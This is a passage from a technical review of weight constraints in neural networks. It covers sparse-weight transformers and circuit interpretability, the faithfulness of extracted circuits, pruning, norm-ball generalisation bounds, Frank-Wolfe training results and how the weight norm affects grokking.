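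Weights can be misleading even when the units at both ends have an obvious meaning. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, but all its signals pass through a vector of 256 numbers. They multiplied the model's matrices together to calculate how strongly each input token directly raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The largest direct effect of the token "IN" is to raise the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model outweigh this effect, so it changes the output very little, and any change it makes is for the worse. Turner, Wu and Batson call such a connection an interference weight.

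Written out in full, the model has about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. After training, Turner and colleagues removed the 70% with the least effect on the output. The loss rose by only about 0.01, but nearly 100 million connections remained, too many for the model to be readable. An L0 constraint instead forces the network to learn with few connections.

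### Training with one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code in this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists weight-sparse training among the methods that aim for interpretability by design.

After every AdamW step, Gao and colleagues kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, a method called hard thresholding. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, until about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A weight at zero still received a gradient, so it could return if a later step made it large enough to be kept.

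With the total number of weights held fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Gao and colleagues also tried producing zeros with learned gates, which gave a slightly higher loss than limiting the nonzero weights directly at every level of sparsity. They compared the two methods by loss rather than by circuit size, so it is unclear whether the smaller circuits depend on how the zeros are produced.

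To measure circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For example, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, or remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

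The search removes a node by replacing its output with its average output over the training text (mean ablation). A node is a single neuron or a single entry (channel) in the vectors that layers read and write. An edge is a nonzero weight between two remaining nodes.

Circuits in a sparse model were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training text. Removing only a circuit's nodes from a sparse model severely harmed the model's performance on the task, so the circuits contained parts the model needed.

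Measuring circuit size by counting edges favours sparse models. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model with one input per receiving node has ten. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the reduction was smaller. Counting edges therefore does not explain the whole advantage, although Drori's models also differed in their number of nonzero weights.

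### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, which moves information between tokens. The head gives each earlier token a share of its attention based on how well that token's "key" matches the current token's "query", then averages the tokens' "values", weighted by those shares.

The circuit works as follows:

1. Two neurons near the input produce different signals. One signal is positive for any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
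2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second signal as its value, which brings the type of mark to the last token. There it raises the score of the matching closing mark.

This circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace such a circuit without choosing a task first.

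This account treats the head's query as constant, and they also tested that simplification. Fixing the query at one value raised the loss by 0.000026 per token over all the training text, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. The constant therefore accounts for most of the query's effect on the loss.

One of the circuit's nodes is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere, and this pattern holds even on text unrelated to the task. Gao and colleagues picked this node as an especially clear example. In more complex tasks, they found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, although to a lesser extent than in dense models.

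### Predicting a failure from a circuit

Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to make a prediction that they could test on new inputs. The circuit's task is to close a list of numbers with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The first attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. A second head applies a threshold to this average, and the model predicts two brackets if the average is above it.

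An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.1. With two open brackets among 10 tokens, the average is 0.2, so the model closes the list correctly. With two among 40 tokens, the average is 0.05, so the model predicts one bracket instead of two.

The full model did make this mistake on long nested lists. It also made the opposite mistake when a comment before a flat list contained unmatched open brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the length mistake too. The researchers predicted errors on new kinds of input and then found them in the full model, which is the best evidence that sparse weights can lead to useful explanations.

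Explaining the circuits took a good deal of human work. Gao and colleagues chose tasks that looked simple, studied three circuits in detail and spent about a day on each. Their drawing of the bracket circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, partly because they removed a layer that amplified the same signal and rescaled another node to compensate. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and parts left out of the account have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be hard to trace without a task in mind.

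### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit can perform a task well without working the same way as the full model. Drori tested this with sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the final pronoun must match the gender of the first name. In the sentences used to extract circuits, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second.

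The full model was right on 81% of sentences in which both names had the same gender, so it was not just choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Drori extracted a circuit 100 times, starting from different random settings, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. Many of those 77 used the wrong rule. They gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the names had the same gender, so someone relying on them would have predicted failures that the model did not make.

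The search could even find circuits for a nonsense task, in which Drori made "is" the correct next word after a male name and "when" the correct next word after a female name. A circuit of about 30 nodes reached over 95% accuracy on this task, while about 10 nodes were enough for a similar loss on the real pronoun task. In another circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens, although the same head focused on the name in the full model.

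These problems arise because removing nodes can change what the others do. Many transformers have normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. When most nodes are removed, these layers amplify the remaining signals, so a few small contributions can produce a confident answer. Preventing this amplification made Drori's circuits much larger. It improved their predictions for same-gender names in one model but worsened them in another.

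Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average because this usually gave smaller circuits. He later suspected that this had made the circuits less faithful. Gao and colleagues used averages, but their circuits also fall short on a stricter test, in which removed nodes take values they had on other text. Drori concludes that the extraction method is flawed and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. A small circuit is only a hypothesis about the model until someone tests its predictions on the full model, as Gao and colleagues did with brackets.

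### The cost of sparse weights and the role of sparse activations

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Scattered zeros do little to speed up computation on existing processors, and training also calculates gradients for weights that are zero. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the method's developers says that weight sparsity is a straightforward way to rule out interference weights, but at "a terrible cost".

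With the number of nonzero weights held fixed, models with more total weights had both a lower loss and smaller circuits. Their units had fewer connections each, and more patterns of connection were possible. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they do not expect the method to produce models as capable as the best dense ones.

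They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate the internal signals of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A test on a different task had a weaker effect.

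Gao and colleagues limited activations (the units' outputs) as well as weights. At many points in the model, they kept only the largest quarter of the activations and set the rest to zero. When they held this activation limit fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights still gave smaller circuits, so the weight limit has an effect of its own. Some activation sparsity improved the results further, but too much made them worse. The comparison does not show how much of the 16-fold reduction in circuit size would remain without the activation limit.

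Changing the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its weighted sum, can make units easier to understand without constraining the weights. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes a language model in which researchers changed only this function. The share of neurons that seemed to match a recognisable concept increased substantially, with little or no loss in performance.

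Another test suggests that a tighter limit on nonzero weights can make units harder to describe. Gao and colleagues restricted every node in a circuit to two output values, as if each concept were either present or absent. This restriction generally harmed circuits less when the model had more nonzero weights, although the results were noisy. A tighter limit therefore leaves fewer connections to read, but it may make each unit's exact output matter more.

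### Explaining one weight at a time

Circuits explain one task, but a weight may do different things in different tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description can say when a single weight matters across all kinds of text. Their test has four steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
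2. Show those passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 short computer programs that try to identify the places where the weight matters.
3. Restore the weight only where a program says it matters, and measure how much of the damage disappears. This share is called recovery.
4. Restore the weight everywhere else instead, and measure the share of the damage that disappears. This is called the inverse.

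A good description has high recovery and a low inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. Restoring it only at the predicted positions leaves an increase of 2, so recovery is 0.8. Restoring it only at the other positions leaves an increase of 9, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse. Here it is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A program that flags more than half of all positions is disqualified, since it could score well on recovery without describing anything specific.

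Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the test to nonzero weights in the feed-forward layers of four models. About 99% of the weights in Gao and colleagues' model were zero, as were about 98% of those in Drori's sparse model. Drori's dense model had the same architecture as the sparse one. The fourth model, Pythia-70m, is an ordinary dense language model. The robust rate counts only weights whose descriptions reliably passed on ten further samples of text.

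| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The robust rate was about six times as high in the sparse model. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

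Weights in the sparse models were easier to describe than those in the dense model, even when removing them caused similar damage. A dense model spreads its computation across more weights, so each has a smaller effect that is harder to measure. The sparse models did have many more weights with large effects, but this doesn't fully explain the difference. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of sparse weights from those of sparse activations, because both sparse models had limits on their activations too.

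Some of the successful descriptions are very simple. For example, one weight matters where the current word is "import" or "from", which begin many lines of Python. A neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero incoming weights, several of which matter for numbers of different lengths. Describing the neuron only as a number detector would leave out these differences between its weights.

### The unexplained majority

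Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights did not pass the robust test. Some had too little effect to measure reliably. But weak effects explain only part of this result, because in the sparse models only about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed.

Another reason is that the descriptions are short programs. One weight helps the model avoid closing a string too early. Its best description scored −0.98 when the programs could use only the current token, but 0.83 when they could also use the previous eight tokens. Other weights may depend on the meaning of a sentence or on events much earlier in the text, which short programs cannot easily detect.

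Some weights may also have no simple role. A weight may take part in several unrelated calculations, or matter only in combination with others. Removing one weight at a time can miss such combinations, and it is misleading when two weights cancel each other. The test therefore gives a lower bound on how many weights a person could understand, but there is no good estimate of the true share.

A reader can also learn from a passing description when a weight matters, but not what it does there. For example, a reader may know that a weight matters at the word "import" without knowing which next words it makes more likely.

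Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard weights at exactly zero as trivially interpretable because they contribute nothing. If these weights counted as explained, a model with 99% zeros and a robust rate of 15% among its nonzero weights would be about 99.2% explained. The zeros help a reader by ruling out direct connections, but nearly all of the 99.2% comes from the constraint itself. The 15% is more informative because only the nonzero weights contribute to the model's computation.

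### Adding sparsity after training

Pruning a trained network also leaves few nonzero weights, but the network has already learned its features without a limit on their number. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether pruning makes image classifiers easier to inspect. Zhang pruned 70% or 90% of the weights from vision transformers trained on ImageNet and retrained the remaining weights. As a control, Zhang retrained an unpruned copy in the same way.

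The pruned weights were more modular, dividing more cleanly into groups with strong internal connections. A modularity score that compares each network with a randomly shuffled copy rose from 0.27 in the original network to 0.54 after 70% pruning and 1.03 after 90%. But the circuits for recognising particular classes did not shrink. Zhang compared circuits that reproduced their own network's decisions equally well. In the original network, these circuits contained an average of 15% of the 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000. In the networks pruned with the main method, they were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or roughly 400 to 600 nodes.

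The pruned circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights at the two levels of pruning, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. Their share of the remaining weights was no smaller. Individual units were also no clearer than in the original network. Retraining alone made them less specific to particular classes, and pruning only partly reversed this. Zhang cites two earlier studies of pruned image classifiers that also found that individual units were no easier to read.

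Zhang's results do not contradict those of Gao and colleagues, because the experiments differ. Gao and colleagues applied the limit while the features were forming, and their sparsest models kept 1 weight in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10. Zhang's method also stops normalisation layers from amplifying the signals that remain after nodes are removed. Without this safeguard, circuits from the most heavily pruned networks looked smaller than they should have. The extraction method that Drori copied from Gao and colleagues lacks this safeguard, so the comparison between sparse and dense language models is worth repeating with the safeguard added.

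It may be possible to obtain sparse connections from a dense model without training it under a weight constraint. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices. Signals then pass through intermediate units, each connected to only a few inputs and a few outputs.

They applied the decomposition to 48 matrices in the language model GPT-2 Small and then adjusted only the nonzero values. For comparison, they trained a weight-sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights, about 27 million, and no limit on its activations. The two models had almost identical losses, 3.44 and 3.45, but the decomposition used about 1/140 as much text. On two of four tasks, the models' circuits were broadly similar in size. On the other two, removing the circuit from the weight-sparse model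 barely harmed its performance or improved it, so the search had not found parts that the model needed.

Yan and colleagues also rewrote one matrix as an exact product of two dense matrices. Circuits then needed more edges than with sparse factors, so the sparsity of the connections made the circuits smaller. This supports the idea that fewer connections help regardless of the procedure that produces them. However, only about 68% of the weights in the weight-sparse model were zero, so the results do not show how the decomposition would compare with a model that had 99.9% zeros, or how such a model would fare without limits on its activations.

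### Corners as landmarks

Another argument for interpretable constraints starts with the shape of the region instead of the number of zeros. It runs as follows:

1. An unbounded number has no natural landmarks. A weight of 5 is large or small only in comparison with something else. A bounded region that includes its boundary provides landmarks, because a weight can reach the limit.
2. The landmarks should be separate points. The surface of an L2 ball is continuous and looks the same in every direction, so no point on it has a special meaning.
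3. The region should be convex and have flat sides, which makes it easier to train within. Its landmarks are then its corners.
4. There should not be too many corners. A hypercube for 784 weights has 2⁷⁸⁴ of them, about 10²³⁶, while an L1 ball has 1,568. Each L1 corner identifies one weight and its sign.
5. Zeros should last. In a simplex, where the weights are nonnegative and have a fixed sum, setting one weight to zero leaves a smaller simplex for the others. Training can then continue among fewer weights.

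The simplex satisfies all five conditions, and its weights can be read as proportions of a whole. For a weight matrix, the corresponding region is the Birkhoff polytope, the set of doubly stochastic matrices. DeepSeek uses these matrices to mix streams. The polytope's corners are permutation matrices, which only rearrange their inputs.

According to the proposal, constrained weights may not be easier to inspect when they are not at corners. In an L1 ball, such a point is almost an arbitrary vector, and a reader learns little more than which corner is nearest. A point inside a simplex gives proportions, but 784 similar proportions would be no easier to understand than 784 ordinary weights. The argument therefore holds only if trained weights end up near corners or on faces with few nonzero weights, which the region alone does not guarantee.

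The author also expects training to be difficult. Projecting weights onto a simplex requires sorting them, which is slow if done throughout the network. Softmax, which divides the weights' exponentials by their sum, is faster, but it tends to make gradients vanish, and applying it repeatedly pushes the weights towards equality. Early experiments suggested that the idea would not be easy to implement.

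Whether weights stay at zero depends on both the constraint region and the update rule. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so it cannot reach a face of the simplex, but projection can. Projection onto an L1 ball also sets small positive or negative weights back to zero as long as they stay below the threshold. This counters one of the proposal's reasons for rejecting the L1 ball, which is that a weight at zero could drift to a small value of either sign.

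The results on language models also weaken the first and third premises. The set of weights allowed by an L0 constraint is neither bounded nor convex, yet Gao and colleagues found readable circuits in models trained under one. Zero was a sufficient reference point in these models, because they could ignore any connection whose weight was zero.

DeepSeek constrains its mixing matrices to the Birkhoff polytope to stabilise training, but they also offer a partial test of whether the constraint makes networks easier to inspect. Each learned matrix is close to the identity, a corner of the polytope that is easy to describe. But the product over many layers lies near the centre, so someone could read each layer correctly and still be wrong about the network as a whole.

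A weight vector at a corner also shows only which input a unit uses. In the first layer of an image classifier, that input is a pixel with a known position. In a later layer, it may be another unit that mixes several concepts, and a weight vector at a corner would not separate those concepts.

### Weights that cannot be negative

When a unit's weights and inputs are all nonnegative, the contributions to its sum cannot cancel, so a reader can compare how much each one adds. Removing a single weight also measures its contribution more reliably, because no negative contribution can offset it.

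There is little direct evidence that constraining weights makes networks easier for people to understand. In *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) studied a related property on three sets of video and sound recordings. They trained networks with nonnegative weights using a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, and estimated how much information the last hidden layer kept about the input for each unit of information about the correct answer.

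Inoue and colleagues found that information was more compact in networks trained with the Hebbian rule than in sparse networks trained with ordinary gradients. It was similarly compact in shallow networks that combined ordinary gradients with nonnegative weights, which suggests that nonnegativity may matter more than the learning rule. The networks with more compact information were sometimes slightly less accurate, and a compact code can still be hard to read.

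Without negative weights, some circuits in sparse language models could need more signals or become less specific. The string-closing circuit uses one signal that is positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones. With only nonnegative weights and signals, it would need a separate signal for each. In Drori's sparse model, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron that responds to verbs of speech. Positive weights raise its output for words such as "said" and "whispered", while negative weights lower it for similar words such as "thought" and "believed". The negative weights make the neuron more specific, and their role is as easy to describe as the role of the positive weights.

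### Readable neurons in dense models

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons in ordinary dense language models describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to separate mixed concepts. They also used neurons to trace circuits. Their results challenge the view that neurons are a poor unit for understanding dense models.

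This finding weakens the case for using constraints to obtain clear units, although a sparse description does not guarantee that each neuron stands for one concept. If many neurons in a dense model are already readable, finding clear neurons in a sparse model does not show that the constraint made them clear. A fair test would have people or programs label neurons from both kinds of model by the same procedure, without knowing which model each neuron came from, and then check the labels on new text.

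The case for fewer connections is less affected. In the one-layer model that Turner and colleagues studied, the input and output tokens had obvious meanings, yet the weights between them were often misleading. Drori's dense model had a robust rate of only 1.5% for individual weights, and readable neurons would not change that. Fewer connections also leave less to inspect. The number-detecting neuron in Gao and colleagues' model has nine nonzero incoming weights, few enough for a person to examine one by one. The same neuron would have 2,048 in a dense model with 2,048 channels, the usual width in their experiments.

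## Whether constraints improve generalisation

The second claimed benefit of constrained weights is better accuracy on new data. Theory gives this some support, because a smaller feasible region contains fewer functions and so fewer ways to fit the training examples by chance. The theory gives usable numbers for linear predictors but rarely for deep networks, and experiments on image classifiers have had mixed results. The most direct experiments fix a network's weight norm and show that this has a large effect on how long some networks take to generalise.

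### Norm balls and the gap between training and test error

Suppose we replace every training label with a coin toss, 1 or −1. These labels contain nothing to learn, so a predictor that matches them has only fitted noise. The Rademacher complexity of a set of predictors measures how well its best member can do this. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, define it for n examples as the average, over coin tosses ξ, of the largest value that any predictor f in the set gives to

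|ξ₁f(x₁) + … + ξₙf(xₙ)|/n.

For a linear predictor f(x) = w · x, this is |w · s|/n, where s = ξ₁x₁ + … + ξₙxₙ. The best w depends on the ball:

- In an L2 ball of radius τ, the best w points along s and gives τ‖s‖₂/n. The random signs make the inputs partly cancel, so the average length of s is at most √n times X₂, the root-mean-square length of the inputs. The complexity is at most τX₂/√n.
- In an L1 ball of radius τ, the best w puts the whole radius on the largest entry of s. With d inputs, none larger than X∞ in magnitude, that entry averages at most X∞√(2n ln 2d). The complexity is at most τX∞√(2 ln(2d)/n).

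Consider a task with two classes, where the sign of the score w · x gives the answer. Let the training loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer with a score of at least 1 in magnitude, with a straight line in between. A standard theorem states that, for at least 95% of randomly drawn training sets, every predictor in the ball satisfies

test error ≤ training loss + 2 × complexity + √(ln 20/(2n)).

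For MNIST's 784 inputs and 60,000 training examples, the last term is only 0.005. The pixel values run from 0 to 1, so X∞ = 1. Their mean is about 0.13 and their standard deviation is about 0.31, so X₂ is about 9.4. Twice the complexity is then 0.031τ for the L1 ball and 0.077τ for the L2 ball.

The L1 ball has the lower figure at the same radius, but it is also the smaller ball. A fairer comparison gives each ball just enough radius to contain the weights that the task needs. The table makes this comparison for a weight vector of Euclidean length 1, spread equally over some of the pixels. The last column replaces the MNIST images with inputs in which every value is 1 or −1, so X₂ is 28. All the figures exclude the 0.005.

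| Pixels in use | L1 norm | Gap bound, L1 ball | Gap bound, L2 ball, MNIST | Gap bound, L2 ball, inputs of ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.077 | 0.229 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.229 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.077 | 0.229 |
| 784 | 28 | 0.877 | 0.077 | 0.229 |

The L1 bound is lower than the L2 bound when the ratio of the weights' L1 norm to their L2 norm is below X₂/(X∞√(2 ln 2d)). This threshold is 2.44 for MNIST, so the L1 bound is lower only if the predictor uses five pixels or fewer. With inputs of ±1, it is lower for predictors that use up to 53 inputs. The threshold is smaller for MNIST because most pixels are black, which gives the images a small L2 norm.

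The L1 ball's advantage grows with the number of irrelevant inputs. Increasing the number of ±1 inputs from 784 to 784,000 would make the L2 bound about 32 times as large but raise the L1 bound by only 39%. Gene data are closer to this case than images are, because they have thousands of measurements, few of which are relevant.

These are upper limits on the gap, so the ball with the lower bound may still give the higher test error. Qasim and Javed note that L1 penalties can become unstable when inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, while L2 penalties remain stable.

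The radius also affects the training loss. A small ball may contain no predictor that scores most examples correctly by a wide enough margin. The tutorial's MNIST classifier, for example, lost accuracy when its weights had length 1. If the ball is too large, the bound on the gap is useless because it exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate. For MNIST, this happens at an L2 radius of about 13 or an L1 radius of about 32.

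### Why the bounds say little about deep networks

For a deep network, Maiale and colleagues measure each weight matrix by the largest L1 norm of any of its rows. They limit the product of these norms to K. For ReLU networks without biases, with L hidden layers and inputs no larger than 1, the complexity is at most

K√(2(L + 1 + ln d)/n).

The number of layers affects the bound on the generalisation gap mainly through K, the product of the weight matrices' norms. With the MNIST figures, the bound is twice the complexity, or 0.034K for one hidden layer and 0.049K for ten, so depth has little effect if K is fixed. But a network with one hidden layer has two matrices, and a network with ten has 11. If every matrix has a norm of 2, K is 4 for the first network and 2,048 for the second, and the bound rises from 0.14 to about 99.

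Real layers often have norms much larger than 2. For example, a unit with 1,024 incoming weights of average size 0.025 has an L1 norm of about 26.

A sharper calculation of the complexity could not remove K. Maiale and colleagues prove that the complexity is at least Ks/(2√2√n), where s is the largest root-mean-square value of any single input. Their proof uses two ReLU units that together compute

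(K/2)(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) = Kx/2.

The permitted set therefore includes functions whose steepness grows in proportion to K, and these can fit noise. The bound has to cover them even if training never finds them. The bound is also the same for any two networks with the same norms, even if one has learned the task and the other has memorised its examples. Rescaling a single ReLU unit can raise K, and therefore the bound, without changing what the network computes or its test error.

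Tightening the limit until the bound becomes useful can leave the network unable to represent functions that the task requires. K caps the network's Lipschitz constant, so a network with K = 2 cannot represent a function that rises three times as fast as its input.

The constraint also rules out some much gentler functions. The absolute value |x| never changes faster than x does, and two ReLU units compute it exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the output row (1, 1) then has an L1 norm of 2. Suppose a network has one hidden layer and the limit is 1 for both of its matrices. Each unit can change the function's slope by at most the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, and these products add up to at most 1. The slope of |x| changes by 2, from −1 to 1, so no such network can represent it, however many units it has.

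### Image classifiers in 2020

In 2020 Pokutta and colleagues tested whether norm limits could match weight decay on large image classifiers. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small images in 100 classes) and ImageNet. They trained the constrained networks using Frank-Wolfe steps with momentum, and tuned both the size of the constraint region and the strength of weight decay. The table gives test accuracy.

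| Training | DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | GoogLeNet, CIFAR-100 | DenseNet121, ImageNet | ResNeXt50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 93.14% | 94.44% | 76.82% | 71.06% | 70.15% |
| SGD with weight decay | 94.01% | 95.13% | 77.50% | 74.89% | 76.09% |
| Frank-Wolfe, L2 ball | 94.46% | 94.58% | 78.88% | 73.46% | 75.77% |
| Frank-Wolfe, L-infinity ball | 94.20% | 94.03% | 76.54% | 72.22% | 73.95% |

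The L2 ball did better than weight decay on two of the five networks and worse on the other three, including both ImageNet networks. Its lead of 1.38 percentage points on CIFAR-100 is well outside the variation between runs. Its lead on CIFAR-10 is less certain, because the paper's appendix gives 94.20% instead of 94.01% for DenseNet121 with weight decay, which would reduce the lead from 0.45 to 0.26 points.

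The L-infinity ball did worse than the L2 ball everywhere. The paper describes the L-infinity ball as better than SGD without weight decay, but it did worse than that baseline on WideResNet and GoogLeNet.

The ImageNet results show the trade-off the theory predicts. This table gives training accuracy and how far it exceeded test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training | DenseNet121, training accuracy | Gap | ResNeXt50, training accuracy | Gap |
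|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 76.95% | 5.9 | 86.77% | 16.6 |
| SGD with weight decay | 75.57% | 0.7 | 83.16% | 7.1 |
| Frank-Wolfe, L2 ball | 71.85% | −1.6 | 78.12% | 2.4 |
| Frank-Wolfe, L-infinity ball | 71.64% | −0.6 | 76.92% | 3.0 |

In both networks, the L2 ball gave the lowest gap, but weight decay gave higher test accuracy because it fitted the training images better. The negative gaps are possible because training accuracy is usually averaged over an epoch while the weights are still changing, and is often measured on randomly altered images.

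It is unclear how much the limits themselves contributed. The L2 radius was 10 to 30 times the expected length of a layer's starting weights, so the weights had a lot of room to grow. Well inside a ball of radius τ, the distance to the oracle's point is close to τ. With the step-size rule that Pokutta and colleagues used here, and leaving momentum aside, the update is then approximately

w ← (1 − η‖g‖₂/τ)w − ηg.

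This is SGD with weight decay of strength ‖g‖₂/τ, which increases with the gradient's norm. The ordinary networks had a constant weight decay of 0.0001. The L2 results may therefore reflect the difference between two weight decay schedules more than the effect of limiting the weights. As in the MNIST experiments, there was no control with projected gradient descent.

Later comparisons also leave this in doubt. The k-support networks were somewhat less accurate than ordinary ones before pruning, and transformers with a spectral limit of 16 needed more text to match a standard network. Perceptrons that could not have small nonzero weights gained a little accuracy on MNIST, but they were trained with a special update rule. Muon's better transfer appeared even in language models with no norm ball constraint.

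### Grokking and the weight norm

A network sometimes fits its training data early and generalises only much later, which researchers call grokking. The standard example is modular addition, where the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by p. With p = 97, the answer for 60 and 50 is 13. A network trained on 30% or 40% of all pairs may soon answer those pairs perfectly but remain at chance accuracy (about 1%) on the rest for thousands of training steps. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs then rises to nearly 100%.

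In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attributed the delay in generalisation to the L2 norm of all the weights. They rescaled the weights to a chosen norm after every training step and recorded the training and test loss reached at each norm. Plotted against the norm, the training loss was L-shaped, falling from high values at small norms to nearly zero beyond a certain norm. The test loss was U-shaped, with its minimum near that same norm.

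A network with large weights can thus fit its training data without generalising. Its training gradient is then close to zero, and only weight decay moves it towards the better region. If each step shrinks the weights by a fraction γ, the norm falls from w₀ to the favourable value w_c in about

ln(w₀/w_c)/γ steps.

Starting at twice the favourable norm, a network would need about 690 steps with γ = 0.001 and 6,900 with γ = 0.0001.

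Liu and colleagues tested how starting weight size and weight decay affect generalisation, using a small network that learned to imitate another network with the same architecture from 100 examples. When the starting weights were twice their usual size, the network did not generalise without weight decay, generalised late with weak decay and sooner with strong decay. The number of steps it took to generalise was inversely proportional to the decay. When the starting weights were half their usual size, it generalised quickly at every decay setting.

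Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on MNIST, but only by enlarging the starting weights and cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000. For modular addition, holding the weights at a small norm almost eliminated the delay in generalisation. They fixed the norm exactly instead of setting an upper limit, so the constraint always affected the weights.

The weight norm often falls when a network generalises. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks on modular addition and division with 384 combinations of settings. Among 14 runs with a clear delay between memorisation and generalisation, the norm at generalisation was a median 0.42 times the norm at memorisation. But the norm at memorisation did not predict when a network would generalise. Doubling the share of pairs used for training cut the time to generalise to about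 a quarter. Weight decay also varied between runs, so these observations can't show that the norm itself controls the timing.

### Holding the norm fixed

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (June 2026) controlled the weight norm directly. They first trained a small network on modular addition without fixing its norm, and measured the norm when test accuracy reached 90%. With modulus p = 59 and 40% of the pairs in the training set, this critical norm was about 54.6. They then repeated the training from the same starting weights, on the same examples. Once the network had memorised the training set, they rescaled all its weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of the critical value.

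| Held norm, as a multiple of the critical norm | Held norm | Median steps to 90% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 |

Each median covers 16 runs. Every run in the first three rows generalised. A few runs in the last row had still not generalised when training stopped at 30,000 steps, so that median is slightly too low.

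When the norm is held between 0.85 and 1.15 times its critical value, the time T grows exponentially with that multiple, ρ, following T ∝ e^(αρ). Across four values of p, a shared α of about 7.5 explains 99.6% of the variation in log T, after allowing each task its own baseline. Raising the held norm by a tenth of the critical value therefore roughly doubles T. At 1.30 times the critical norm, T was shorter than this law predicts.

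A network can generalise without passing through the critical norm. Unconstrained networks generalise near that norm because weight decay brings them there at about the time they learn the rule. The norm can also be too low. In a fifth, smaller task (p = 31), networks held at 0.85 times the critical norm memorised the training pairs but did not generalise before training stopped.

Three comparisons clarify the result:

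- Rescaling the weights once and then releasing them changed the time by a factor of only 1.2, because training soon restored the norm.
- Networks held below the critical norm generalised no sooner than stronger weight decay would have made them, so the faster learning isn't evidence of a separate benefit from fixing the norm.
- No setting of weight decay reproduced the long delays above the critical norm.

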